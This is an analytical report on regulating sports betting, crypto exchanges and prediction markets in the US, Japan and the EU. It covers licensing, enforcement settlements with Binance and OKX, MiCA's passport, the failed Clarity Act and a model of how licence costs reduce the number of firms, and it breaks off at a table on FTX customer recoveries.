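Federal coercion clearly held back the spread of sports betting. While the 1992 law stood, Nevada was the only state with full sports betting, and seven more opened within eight months of the ruling. The ruling explains when the spread began, but not which states joined or in what order. Federal law may now be encouraging the spread, since exchanges such as Kalshi offer sports contracts even in some states that refuse to license bookmakers.

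The estimates could also change as more states decide. Mallinson and Jansa examined 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted, and found that key results depended on how far a policy had spread when researchers studied it. Sports betting is legal in 39 states, and the other 11 have unusual constitutions, strong tribal claims or few neighbours.

### The companies' campaigns

The four channels describe how governments affect one another, but the same few companies have also been lobbying in state after state. If a company wins in one state and moves its lobbying money to the one next door, legalisation will appear to spread between neighbours even if their legislators ignore each other.

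*Online sportsbooks bet $136 million on state politics during 2026 midterms* (Legum, 2026) traced at least that much spending, across 36 states and 948 candidates. DraftKings gave $56.2 million directly and FanDuel $41.8 million. The industry's support for state candidates rose from about $4 million in 2024, when nearly all its money went into Missouri's ballot measure, to $107 million in 2026. Some of the 2026 money was spent defending permission the companies already had. In Pennsylvania, an industry-funded group spent more than $700,000 on the primary of a state senator who had helped remove a betting tax increase from the budget. Its advertisements praised his support for President Trump and did not mention gambling. He won by 35 points, so the spending may not have decided the race.

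In states that have not legalized sports betting, the companies try to change who sits in the legislature. A group funded by FanDuel and DraftKings spent more than $2.2 million on advertisements against Rusty Glover, a gambling opponent running for the Alabama Senate in a district of fewer than 150,000 people, according to Bloomberg Government's *DraftKings, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz Flood Cash to State Races* (2026). In Georgia, after the House refused to hold a referendum, the industry put more than $10 million into legislative races.

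## How crypto exchanges moved from enforcement actions to licences

Crypto exchanges, like bookmakers, had to deal with American states one at a time. A company that takes in customers' money and sends it on usually needs a money-transmitter licence from each state where it has customers, and operating without one can be a federal crime. But legislators wrote most state licensing laws for cheque cashers and wire services, and it was debatable whether they covered bitcoin. New York was the first state to create a licence specifically for crypto businesses.

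### New York's BitLicense

Benjamin Lawsky, New York's financial regulator, issued the rules in June 2015. They applied at the point of consumption, so any business that stored, exchanged or transmitted virtual currency for New Yorkers needed a licence, soon known as a BitLicense, wherever it was based. Licensees had to hold capital, keep customers' coins in full, check customers' identities, appoint a compliance officer and a security officer, and get the regulator's approval before launching a new product.

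The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put the total cost of applying at about $100,000. Several firms blocked New Yorkers instead of applying. Kraken said that compliance would cost more than it could earn in the state. ShapeShift, which swapped one token for another, left because it did not want to start identifying its customers. Bitfinex and others also left.

Under an arrangement called grandfathering, firms that applied by August 2015 could keep operating while they waited for a licence. About 22 applied in time. Two payments companies got the first licences, Circle in September 2015 and Ripple in 2016. Coinbase, now the largest American exchange, got the third in January 2017. It had waited about 17 months but kept its New York customers throughout, while Kraken had none. Applying early therefore gave a firm a protected position even before the regulator approved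 it.

The firms that left New York did not lose much at first, since the state has about 6 per cent of the country's population. Other states were slow to copy its rules, and California passed a comparable law only in 2023. The licence was still worth having, because banks and large investors trust New York's regulator, and holders advertised it. Licensed firms were also supervised. In 2023 Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance after the regulator found that it had let thousands of suspicious-transaction alerts pile up.

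### Japan after Mt. Gox

Japan acted after the collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading. In February 2014 the company stopped withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy protection. It said about 850,000 bitcoins were missing, most of them customers', though it later found 200,000. No Japanese regulator had been responsible for overseeing it.

Japan's parliament amended the Payment Services Act in 2016, and from April 2017 an exchange had to register with the Financial Services Agency (FSA), the country's financial regulator. The law recognised crypto as a means of payment. An exchange needed capital of at least ¥10 million, then about $90,000, and had to keep customers' assets separate from its own, check identities and submit to audits. The FSA registered the first 11 exchanges in September 2017.

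Japan also grandfathered existing firms. One of them, Coincheck, was advertising heavily while its application was pending. In January 2018 thieves stole tokens worth about ¥58 billion ($530 million) that Coincheck had kept in a wallet connected to the internet. Customers could easily have assumed that a company operating openly months after the law took effect had passed the FSA's checks.

The FSA then inspected the waiting firms, suspended some and refused its first application in June 2018. Most of the 16 firms that had been operating while their applications were pending gave up. Coincheck repaid its customers, sold itself to the online broker Monex for ¥3.6 billion and registered in January 2019.

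### Binance

In March 2018 the FSA warned a fast-growing exchange called Binance that it was serving Japanese residents without registration. Changpeng Zhao had founded it in China the year before and left when China banned exchanges. Binance announced that it would move to Malta, whose prime minister welcomed it. But it never got a Maltese licence, and in 2020 Malta's financial regulator said that it did not supervise the company. By then Binance claimed to have no headquarters. Unlike the online casinos described earlier, which chose a lenient home regulator, Binance became the largest exchange in the world without any home regulator.

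Binance also kept serving Americans. In 2019 it said it would block them and opened a separate American exchange, but employees helped its largest American customers hide where they were. Prosecutors said Zhao had told staff it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". From 2018 to 2022 Binance matched about $900 million of trades between users in the United States and Iran, in breach of American sanctions.

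Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking sanctions law, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, leave the United States completely and accept independent monitors. Zhao also pleaded guilty, paid a $50 million fine and resigned as chief executive. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but in April 2024 the judge sentenced him to four months.

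### OKX

OKX, another large exchange, had officially barred Americans since 2017 but handled more than $1 trillion of their transactions. One employee advised a customer to enter a random country when signing up. In February 2025 OKX's operating company pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It agreed to forfeit about $420 million, roughly its fees from American customers, and to pay an $84 million fine.

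Two months later OKX opened to Americans legally, through a sister company that already held state licences.

### Coinbase

Coinbase, by contrast, was an American company with state licences and had been listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange since 2021. In June 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of shares and other investments, sued it for running an unregistered securities exchange.

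The case depended on whether the tokens that Coinbase listed were securities. The usual test comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove and offered to tend the trees for the buyers. The Court held that this was an investment contract, and so a security, because the buyers put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's work. The SEC argued that many tokens were securities for the same reason, since their buyers expect the developers to make the tokens more valuable. Coinbase replied that someone who buys a token on an exchange has no contract with the developers. It had also asked the SEC to write rules for tokens, and the SEC had refused.

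In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase proceed. The SEC dropped it in February 2025, a month after the change of administration and before any court had decided whether Coinbase had broken the law. Coinbase paid nothing, and the dismissal bars the SEC from bringing the same claims again. The SEC said that it dropped the case to help reform its approach to crypto and that it had not judged the merits of the claims.

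### Why a settlement can lead to a licence

| Exchange | How the case ended | What it gave up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | Guilty plea, November 2023 | $4.3 billion, its founder as chief executive, the US market | Full licence in Dubai, April 2024; licences in Abu Dhabi, December 2025 |
| OKX | Guilty plea, February 2025 | $504 million | Legal opening in the United States, April 2025 |
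| Coinbase | SEC dropped the suit, February 2025 | Nothing | Continued its US business |

A regulator considering a licence application has to judge whether the applicant is honest and solvent. It cannot do this while prosecutors are investigating, because nobody knows how large the penalty will be or who will go to prison. Banks and investors have the same difficulty. A settlement sets the penalty, and often requires the firm to replace its managers and accept a monitor who reports on it. A regulator that considers a later application can then attribute the offence to the previous managers.

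A conviction can still be an obstacle to getting a licence, particularly for an individual. Binance reportedly got its Dubai licence only after Zhao gave up voting control of the local company. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. Months earlier, an Abu Dhabi fund had used a dollar stablecoin issued by the Trump family's crypto company to buy a $2 billion stake in Binance.

Besides settling with regulators, a company can return to a market by buying an exchange that is already authorised there. Binance returned to Japan this way in 2022, a year before its guilty plea in the United States, by buying a small registered exchange. Polymarket later bought a licensed exchange in the United States.

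Critics say these settlements let a firm pay for past lawbreaking with the money the lawbreaking earned. The prosecutors in Zhao's case shared this worry and told the judge that a light sentence would not deter others tempted to "build fortunes and business empires by breaking U.S. law".

The amounts give this view some support. OKX handed back about $420 million in fees and paid a further fifth of that amount. A firm that expected those terms would profit, on average, if it thought its chance of being caught was below about 83 per cent. Binance paid more than three times the roughly $1.35 billion that the CFTC estimated it had earned in fees from American customers, which lowers the threshold to about 31 per cent.

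Both figures are rough, and the real thresholds are lower because fees are not profits. But large American traders also made the exchanges busier and more attractive to customers everywhere, and the forfeitures did not remove that advantage. A firm that obeyed the law and stayed out of the United States had no way to recover the customers it lost by doing so.

### The EU's crypto passport

Until the end of 2024, an exchange that wanted customers across the EU had to follow each country's rules, most of which only required it to register under anti-money-laundering law. Some countries were strict. The Dutch central bank fined Binance €3.3 million in 2022 for operating without registration, and Binance left the Netherlands in 2023 because it could not register there.

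The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which the EU adopted in 2023, replaced the earlier registration rules with one licence. Its rules for exchanges took effect on 30 December 2024, though countries could let existing firms keep operating without a licence until as late as 1 July 2026. By then, far fewer firms had licences than had registered before.

An exchange applies to the authority of the member state where it has its registered office. It must do at least part of its business in that state, and have its effective management in the EU and at least one director who lives there. The application describes the business, its owners and managers, its computer systems, its controls against money laundering and how it separates customers' assets from its own. A trading platform needs capital of €150,000 or a quarter of the previous year's fixed costs, whichever is higher.

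The authority has 25 working days to check that the application is complete and another 40 to decide. It can pause the process for up to 20 working days to ask questions. Once licensed, the exchange tells its home authority which other countries it wants to serve, and can start there within 15 days. Without a pause, the process can take about 15 weeks, compared with the 17 months that Coinbase waited for a licence in New York alone.

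Other member states cannot require the exchange to get their approval or open an office. A host regulator that suspects wrongdoing must normally raise this with the home authority first, and can act itself only if the problem continues. The Dutch central bank, which had kept Binance out, could not keep out an exchange licensed by another member state. In gambling, by contrast, a member state can still refuse to rely on the home regulator's judgement.

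### ESMA's review of Malta

Malta was among the first to license large exchanges under MiCA. It had regulated crypto under its own law since 2018 and offered firms already licensed under that law a quicker procedure. In January 2025 it licensed OKX, four weeks before OKX's guilty plea in the United States. That April a separate Maltese agency fined OKX's local company about €1.1 million for earlier failures to control money laundering.

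The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, then reviewed Malta's work. A committee of staff from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and other countries' regulators examined how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed and then supervised one exchange, which ESMA did not name. In results published on 10 July 2025, the committee was satisfied with the MFSA's staffing and expertise, and mostly with its supervision, but concluded that it had only partially met expectations on the licence. The MFSA had granted the licence while some material issues remained unresolved, and the committee thought it should have been more thorough.

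According to Regulation Tomorrow, ESMA also advised every national regulator to look more closely at conflicts of interest between a firm's services, governance and dealings within the corporate group, computer systems run by affiliates or subcontractors, the promotion of unregulated products, and whether the regulator's own resources are keeping up with a firm's growth. The gaps in the Maltese file were probably similar. An international exchange often gets its licence through a small European company that relies on its foreign parent for software, staff and trading, so a regulator that examines only the European company can miss most of the business.

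In its reply, MFSA (2025) welcomed the review as confirmation that it was "largely meeting expectations", described the criticism only as "opportunities to enhance processes", and promised to adopt the recommendations. It also cited seven years of experience with crypto and, for 2024, more than 200 inspections and 134 enforcement actions, with penalties totalling €926,485. The penalties average about €6,900 per action, which would do little to deter a global exchange, although the MFSA says it prefers to get problems corrected.

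The review is good evidence that a home regulator can license a firm too early. But it covered only one licence in one country, so it does not show that Malta was laxer than Luxembourg, Ireland or Austria, which also licensed large exchanges.

### The dispute over central supervision

In September 2025 the market regulators of France, Italy and Austria called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly, saying national authorities were applying MiCA in very different ways. The head of the French regulator said France might refuse to accept another country's licence, and compared this to an atomic weapon. Refusing would be legally difficult, since MiCA gives a licensed firm the right to serve the whole EU.

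Malta objected that central supervision would add a layer of bureaucracy and be less efficient. Malta had a commercial interest in saying so, because firms choose it partly for its regulator. But France also has an interest, since central supervision would weaken a smaller rival. Malta's stronger argument is that a regulator in the same city as a firm can know its managers well, whereas ESMA would have to hire a large staff. The argument for ESMA is that it gains nothing when a firm picks one country over another.

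In December 2025 the European Commission went further than the three regulators and proposed to put all crypto firms under ESMA. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before the proposal becomes law.

### Election spending and the Clarity Act

The United States has no single licence like MiCA's. The industry's main hope for one set of federal rules was the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which would have divided oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, with the CFTC getting most of it (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). Critics saw this as an attempt to get the weaker supervisor, because the CFTC is much smaller. The industry denied this and said that the existing rules changed with whoever controlled the White House, a claim that the Coinbase case makes hard to dispute.

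Crypto companies had spent heavily to support the bill. In 2024 they spent $133 million on congressional races, including tens of millions to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was a prominent critic of crypto. By mid-September 2026 they had spent $206 million on the midterm elections, more than any other corporate interest. These figures come from *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver 2026), an article hostile to the industry. The online bookmakers spent less and focused on state politics, whereas crypto companies needed Congress.

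The House passed the bill by a wide margin in July 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee later approved its own version. By July 2026 Congress had largely agreed on how to divide the work between the agencies, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (2026). The remaining disputes were about ethics rules and stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth a fixed amount, usually a dollar.

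On 15 September the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to take up the bill, which needed 60 votes to proceed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that all the Democrats and four Republicans were opposed. Three of those Republicans were worried about lending by community banks, which could lose deposits to crypto products. The fourth, Thom Tillis, supported the bill but switched sides at the last minute, a procedural move that The Contrarian's *CLARITY Act Fails in the Senate* (2026) explains lets Republican leaders bring the question back later. Even with all four votes the bill would have been seven short, so the Democrats decided the outcome.

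Their main public objection was to the president's own business. Canter and Swartz (2026), in *On Crypto, Congress Has a Moment of Clarity*, say that Trump made more than $1.4 billion from crypto in 2025 and that the bill's ethics provisions allowed more than they restricted. Canter and Swartz both campaigned against the bill, but the Associated Press also reported that ethics safeguards were a major obstacle in the negotiations.

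The industry had threatened to do to other Democrats what it did to Brown, and none of them gave way. Davis-Diver credits voters' anger at corruption. The timing may also have mattered, because the vote came seven weeks before an election, when few Democrats wanted to give the president a victory. The industry's campaign spending may have helped it in the House, and in 2025 Congress did pass a law on stablecoins. But a threat of such spending probably works best on an issue that few voters notice, and by September the president's crypto income had drawn attention to this one.

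### What the SEC and the CFTC have done

The agencies have been trying to make some of the bill's changes under their existing powers. The SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets on 18 August, four weeks before the Senate vote. A start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years by selling tokens without registering them as securities, and a larger issuer could raise up to $75 million a year. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) also describes how a token's status as an investment could end. The issuer would certify that it had finished the work it promised buyers, or had stopped for good, and the investment contract would end. This follows the reasoning in the orange grove case, since nobody can profit from the work of a manager who has left.

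According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Proposes New Rules for Investment Contracts Involving Crypto Assets* (2026), the proposal would also override state registration requirements for these sales by defining the buyers as "qualified purchasers", because federal law already exempts sales to such purchasers from those requirements. In September the SEC went further for shares traded as crypto tokens, giving platforms a five-year exemption that lets them trade these shares without counting as exchanges.

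The CFTC followed on 5 October with a plan for a federal licence for crypto exchanges. It has no general power over spot trading, in which a customer buys the asset itself, and only Congress can give it that power. But it can regulate sales of commodities to the public on credit, unless the buyer receives the goods within 28 days. It used this power in December 2025, when the exchange Bitnomial listed the first such crypto product on a CFTC-regulated market.

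Suppose Ann, who bought the football contract, now buys $1,000 of bitcoin. The purchase falls within the CFTC's authority if she borrows $500 of it from the exchange, but generally not if she pays in full and the exchange offers no credit. If the exchange offers credit and she pays in full anyway, the CFTC's plan could still cover the purchase in some cases, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFTC Charts Federal Path for Retail Crypto Transactions and Cryptoasset Markets* (2026). An exchange could then bring much of its ordinary business under federal rules by offering loans that many customers never take. The form of the product also determined Kalshi's regulator.

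Crypto exchanges could choose whether to join the federal system that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is considering. Those that joined would follow one set of federal rules instead of the states' money-transmitter laws, prove that they hold customers' assets and route trades through registered brokers, according to *US commodities regulator proposes new federal crypto oversight rules* (Lang and Shakil, 2026). "Signing up with 50 different state regimes is tough," the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, told CNBC. The proposal is still an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency drafts a rule. Comments are due by 14 December, according to *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026). States may also resist, as they have with event contracts, if the final rule takes away their power to license exchanges.

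Rules made this way are easier to undo than a statute. SEC chair Paul Atkins has said only Congress can provide a durable framework. In November Democrats won control of both houses, and on the 25th Elizabeth Warren and other members of the Senate Banking Committee published letters asking Atkins to withdraw the August proposal and the September exemption. They argued the proposal would give crypto special treatment with less oversight, according to *Senate Banking Democrats Urge SEC Chair Atkins to Withdraw Regulation Crypto Assets* (HedgeCo, 2026).

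The letters do not bind the SEC. Atkins has since said that its staff should start work on formal rules for tokenised shares in the coming months, according to CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026). A later commission could let the five-year exemption lapse, but to repeal a formal rule it would have to publish a proposal, take comments and defend its reasons in court.

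## Why licensing reduces the number of firms

Crypto firms needed a licence under MiCA to keep serving Europeans after 1 July 2026, and most of the firms that had registered under the old national rules did not have one. Part of the reason is that a small exchange has to employ a compliance officer, pass audits and check identities much as a large one does, so the cost of a licence takes a bigger share of its revenue. A flat cost would burden a small AI developer in the same way.

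### The arithmetic

Suppose a licence costs a firm F a year, including fees, staff and audits, and the firm has a share m of its revenue left after its other costs. The firm can pay for the licence only if its revenue is at least F/m, so a market where customers spend M a year has room for at most mM/F firms.

Suppose customers spend €500 million a year and firms keep 20 per cent of it, so the whole industry has €100 million a year to spend on licences. These figures and the licence costs below are invented.

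| Yearly cost of a licence | Revenue a firm needs | Most firms the market can hold |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €10 million | 50 |
| €10 million | €50 million | 10 |

These are maximums, and a market reaches them only if every firm is as small as it can afford to be. If one firm takes 60 per cent of the revenue, the others share €200 million, and the maximum falls to 21 firms at the lower cost and five at the higher.

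If the same €500 million is spread evenly over ten countries, each with its own €2 million licence, a firm that serves all ten pays €20 million and needs €100 million of revenue, so there is room for five such firms. A firm that serves one country pays only €2 million, but its market is €50 million, which also supports five firms. If every firm served one country, there could still be 50 across the ten, but each customer could choose among at most five. In general, requiring n separate licences cuts the number of firms available to each customer from mM/F to mM/(nF). With a passport, a firm pays only once, and the number returns to mM/F.

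Kraken was applying this test in 2015 when it left New York because compliance would cost more than it could earn there.

Firms also have fixed costs unrelated to regulation. If each firm in the example must also spend €8 million a year on software and advertising, the market can support ten firms with a €2 million licence and five with a €10 million licence. The licence costs five times as much, but the number of firms only halves. Licensing therefore reduces the number of firms most when the business is otherwise cheap to start. A licence can also enlarge the market, since banks and cautious customers may be more willing to deal with regulated firms. But even without the software and advertising costs, spending in the example would have to grow from €500 million to €2.5 billion to keep 50 firms at the higher licence cost.

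### Crypto firms before and after MiCA

*Europe's crypto reset* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by May 2026 fewer than one in five of the EU's 1,200-plus registered crypto firms, or about 250 at most, had a MiCA licence. *Thousands of crypto firms miss EU license deadline* (Hodge, 2026) gives a much higher number of firms left without one. The totals presumably differ because national registers were never uniform and one firm could appear on several of them.

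Many registered firms had little business to lose, so a fall of four-fifths doesn't show that a licence costs five times as much as a registration did. Estonia is an earlier example. In March 2022 it raised the minimum capital for a crypto firm from €12,000 to at least €100,000 and required a real connection with the country. Almost 400 firms gave up or lost their permission in little more than a year, and 100 remained. Officials found business plans copied between firms and board members who did not know they were on the board, and customers lose nothing when firms like these leave the market.

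Binance and Bitget, two of the world's largest exchanges, were still not on the EU's register on 1 December 2026, according to iProUP's *Europa moderniza su registro cripto* (2026). Cost does not explain Binance's absence either, since a company that could pay American authorities $4.3 billion can afford a compliance department. Regulators also judge a firm's owners, structure and record, which the model leaves out. Coinbase, which had held American licences for years, got its MiCA licence in Luxembourg in June 2025.

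The passport should instead give customers in small countries more firms to choose from. A customer in Slovenia, for example, could once use only firms registered there, and can now use any firm that holds a licence anywhere in the EU and offers its service in Slovenia. The number of firms in Europe may therefore have fallen while the choice in Slovenia grew, but a count of licences cannot show whether this happened.

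### American bookmakers and the cost of many licences

A bookmaker in the United States pays the cost of licensing again in each state where it operates, because each state issues its own licence. The business is concentrated, as the model predicts. Late in 2020, Flutter's American sportsbooks, FanDuel and the much smaller Fox Bet, held 47 per cent of the market across the 11 states where they operated, according to Front Office Sports' *Flutter Reports*. In 2025 FanDuel still had roughly 40 per cent of national online revenue, and DraftKings had about a third.

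In New York, the price of the licence explains little of the reduction in the number of firms. The state charges an operator $25 million for ten years, or $2.5 million a year. Adding a generous $7.5 million a year for compliance staff and systems brings F to $10 million. Bookmakers there win more than $2 billion a year from customers. If they kept only a tenth of that after New York's 51 per cent tax and their other costs, it would cover F for 20 firms. New York has eight (Tupikova 2026, *New York's NFL Opener*), because officials set the number directly when they picked nine operators in a 2021 competition.

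Advertising explains more than the cost of a licence does. Wynn, the casino company, closed its betting app in eight states in 2023, although it already held licences in all of them, and blamed the outsized marketing that the business continued to require. In the model's terms, the €8 million for software and advertising mattered more than the €2 million for the licence.

Bookmakers' winnings also swing from week to week, which is harder on a small firm. In the opening week of the 2026 football season, New York's bookmakers kept 2.85 per cent of the $595 million that customers bet, because the local teams won. In October they kept about 9 per cent of a record $2.79 billion, based on figures in *New York Sets Monthly Sports Betting Handle Record in October* (Tupikova, 2026).

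FanDuel had 27 per cent of American online casino revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Miller, 2026, *FanDuel iGaming growth slows to 8% as players rise 24%*), well below its share of sports betting. States also license casino games one by one, so the cost of licences cannot explain the difference. FanDuel's customers came from fantasy sports, and a list of sports fans is worth more to a bookmaker than to a casino.

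### Event contracts and the pull of a busy exchange

An exchange for event contracts needs one federal designation. If Kalshi wins its dispute with the states, that designation will let an exchange operate nationwide, and the model predicts more firms than in sports betting. But the market is far more concentrated than sports betting.

In October 2026 Kalshi handled $98.15 billion in trades and Polymarket's American exchange $14.77 billion, which gave Kalshi 87 per cent of their combined volume. The volumes come from *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) on Everything-PR, a public relations company's site that relies on data from the tracker DeFi Rate. CoinMarketCap's *Kalshi Controls 89% of U.S. Prediction Markets as Legal Battles Mount* puts Kalshi's share of the American market at 89 per cent.

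The dollar volumes can overstate what traders spend, because trackers usually count a contract at the $1 it might pay. An unlikely bet bought for 5 cents therefore adds a whole dollar. The CFTC's June proposal put all event-contract trading at only about $1.5 billion a month, presumably because it used older data or a narrower measure. Kalshi's share is more reliable than its total volume if the two exchanges' customers buy similar contracts.

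Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, probably explains most of the concentration. Suppose Ann buys a hundred contracts at 60 cents and immediately decides to sell. On a busy exchange she can sell them at 59 cents, so she loses $1 plus about $3.40 in fees on the two trades at Kalshi's 2025 rates, or $4.40 in all. On a quiet exchange with no fees, the best offer may be 55 cents, so she loses $5. She therefore chooses the busy exchange, and her order makes it a little busier. British betting exchanges show the same effect under a single national licence. Smarkets and Betdaq have charged lower commission than Betfair for years but have stayed much smaller.

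Gouker and Ramsey (2026), in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing*, doubt that price matters so much to ordinary customers. They note that Betfair has good prices but only a small share of British online betting, while DraftKings and FanDuel dominate American betting without usually offering the best prices. They credit DraftKings' and FanDuel's success to marketing, bonuses and a pleasant app. Both views can be right, because most customers may choose a type of product for reasons other than price while the professionals who take the other side of their trades still gather on the busiest exchange.

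Even so, many companies have entered the business. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026) lists Kalshi and Polymarket alongside apps from other companies, including the brokers and crypto companies Robinhood, Coinbase, Crypto.com and Gemini, and the betting firms FanDuel, DraftKings and Underdog. Not all of them had to build an exchange. Robinhood began by passing its customers' orders to Kalshi, so the two companies shared the cost of one designation. Customers can therefore see many brands while most trading happens in one place. Some entrants have already been sold, including Underdog, which the online broker IG Group bought in July, according to Dawson (2026) in *GI North America Review*.

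Bookmakers are entering prediction markets partly because their own market has stopped growing. The American Gaming Association, their trade body, expected legal bets on the 2026 football season to reach $29.5 billion, against $29.4 billion the year before (Tupikova 2026, *AGA*). Prediction markets took the growth. They needed only one licence, but they also paid no state betting tax, so the flat forecast does not show how much the single licence helped them.

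### Early entrants and late ones

FanDuel's event contracts are the clearest case of late entry. The company feared for its state betting licences and did not open its app until the end of 2025, after Kalshi had offered sports contracts for most of a year. FanDuel's parent, Flutter, planned to spend $200 million to $300 million on the app in 2026 and hoped to lead the market by the spring, according to Legal Sports Report's *FanDuel Cuts Profit Outlook Amid Prediction Markets Launch, Bad NFL Run*. Rybaltowski's *DraftKings ready to go on 'offence' vs. prediction rivals* (2026) describes FanDuel as still hesitant in August, while DraftKings was pushing hard.

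In the third quarter FanDuel's customers traded $119 million of contracts, and although that volume was growing fast, Kalshi's customers traded more than 800 times as much in October alone. *Flutter Trims 2026 Outlook After Sports Results And Brazil Closure* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the adjusted American profit of Flutter, FanDuel's owner, fell by 94 per cent to $3 million, mainly because of FanDuel's prediction-market app and a launch in Alberta, Canada. Flutter lost a place in the new market by waiting, but its chief executive said that prediction markets had so far had little effect on its existing customers.

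A lead of a few weeks gives a firm little advantage. Nadex listed Super Bowl contracts before Kalshi did, but Kalshi still came to dominate the market. Kalshi's lawsuit over election contracts mattered because it left the CFTC less willing to stop the sports contracts that followed. The election contracts themselves did not win Kalshi the market. Kalshi and Polymarket together handled $2.7 billion of trading on the midterm elections (Radde, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*), a small fraction of what Kalshi alone handled in October.

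DraftKings and FanDuel's early start in fantasy sports, whose legality was disputed, helped them more in sports betting than William Hill's early start as a licensed bookmaker helped it. William Hill had run legal sportsbooks in Nevada since 2012, six years before the Supreme Court allowed other states to legalise sports betting. DraftKings and FanDuel had no betting licences, but they had customers across most of the country who already paid to play fantasy sports on their phones. The two companies took most of the new market, and the casino company Caesars bought William Hill in 2021.

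Days after the court's 2018 ruling, the Anglo-Irish bookmaker Paddy Power Betfair, now Flutter, agreed to take control of FanDuel at a price so low that investors with a prior claim took all the proceeds. FanDuel's founders received nothing and sued. Paddy Power Betfair had stayed out of American sports betting until the law changed, and then bought an early entrant's customers. Polymarket, by contrast, already had customers and bought a licence.

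Other late entrants have done something similar. Fanatics, which already sold team shirts to millions of sports fans, bought the American business of the bookmaker PointsBet in 2023 and gained share in New York's betting market in October 2026.

Poker is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because two rivals faced the same American law in 2006 and chose differently. PartyGaming, the market leader, had been worth more than £4 billion when it listed in London in 2005. It obeyed the law and left the American market, then merged with Bwin, and the combined company sold for about £1.1 billion in 2016. PokerStars stayed, and its owner sold for $4.9 billion, about £2.9 billion, in 2014. Leaving did help a little in the end, because it made PartyGaming's buyer, now called Entain, an acceptable partner for the casino company MGM. Their joint venture, BetMGM, is one of the larger American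 operators.

Coinbase is evidence on the other side. It waited for licences and is the largest exchange in the United States, while Binance, which served Americans without permission, has had to leave the American market. However, the SEC accused Coinbase of running an unregistered exchange, and Binance, which built its global business by breaking the rules, is still far larger worldwide.

### When breaking the rules first paid

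The firms that gained most from going first kept their customers when the law changed. DraftKings and FanDuel paid $6 million each to settle New York's claims of misleading advertising, and they still had their players when sports betting became legal. PokerStars kept its players in other countries, and their business made the company valuable enough to settle and return to the United States. Polymarket kept operating offshore while it was supposed to exclude Americans. All four companies paid financial penalties and stayed in business. Full Tilt and Intrade collapsed, so neither had a business to bring into a legal market.

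Operating before getting a licence also worked better for firms that reached customers directly. PokerStars had its own software, and Polymarket's users paid in crypto, although both needed some help to stay hidden from the authorities. A firm that depends on banks, brokers or listed companies needs the licence earlier. Robinhood could not have sent millions of its customers' orders to an unlicensed exchange, so Kalshi's licence gave it an advantage in the United States that Polymarket's bigger following abroad did not offset.

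The timing of the legal change matters as much as either of these. If New Jersey had lost in the Supreme Court in 2018, DraftKings and FanDuel would have remained fantasy sports companies despite their heavy spending on advertising. Nobody could have been sure of the ruling when the two companies were signing up players in 2015.

Legislators can make rule-breaking less profitable before a market opens. Nevada's 2013 online poker law denied licences for five years to companies that had taken American bets after 2006. New Jersey passed no such bar and let PokerStars in. Flutter held 47 per cent of American sports betting about two and a half years after the Supreme Court's ruling. In a market that settles that quickly, a five-year exclusion would probably cost a firm more than any of the fines.

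## What licensing did for customer safety, and when permission was withdrawn

If licensing leaves customers with fewer firms to choose from, those firms should at least be safer. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a good test of this, because the FTX group owned several crypto exchanges that operated under different rules.

### FTX in Japan, the United States and the Bahamas

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and ran its main exchange from the Bahamas, through a company incorporated in Antigua. His trading firm, Alameda Research, could borrow the exchange's customer deposits almost without limit. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing, and the group filed for bankruptcy in the United States on 11 November. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

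FTX's Japanese customers waited a little over three months to withdraw their assets. Japan had tightened its rules after the Coincheck theft, and since 2020 exchanges have had to put customers' cash in a trust and keep at least 95 per cent of their crypto in wallets with no internet connection. They must also hold enough crypto of their own to cover the rest. The day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the authorities ordered its Japanese company to keep its assets in the country. On 21 February 2023, FTX Japan reopened withdrawals of cash and crypto to everyone with a verified account on Liquid, an exchange FTX had bought (FTX Japan, 2023). It was the first FTX company to do so, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Unit in Japan Becomes First to Resume Customer Withdrawals* (2023).

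LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange that FTX had bought in 2021, stayed out of FTX's bankruptcy. The CFTC had licensed its clearing house on condition that it kept customers' assets separate, passed monthly, quarterly and annual examinations, and held a year's operating costs in a reserve that nobody could borrow against. Markets Media's *CFTC Has Feet on the Ground at LedgerX* lists these terms and reports that a CFTC commissioner, Kristin Johnson, described officials checking on the money daily, if not hourly. At the Senate hearing recorded in the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Why Congress Needs to Act*, a speaker called LedgerX the one exception in the story.

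| Exchange | Who had authorised it | What customers recovered |
|---|---|---|
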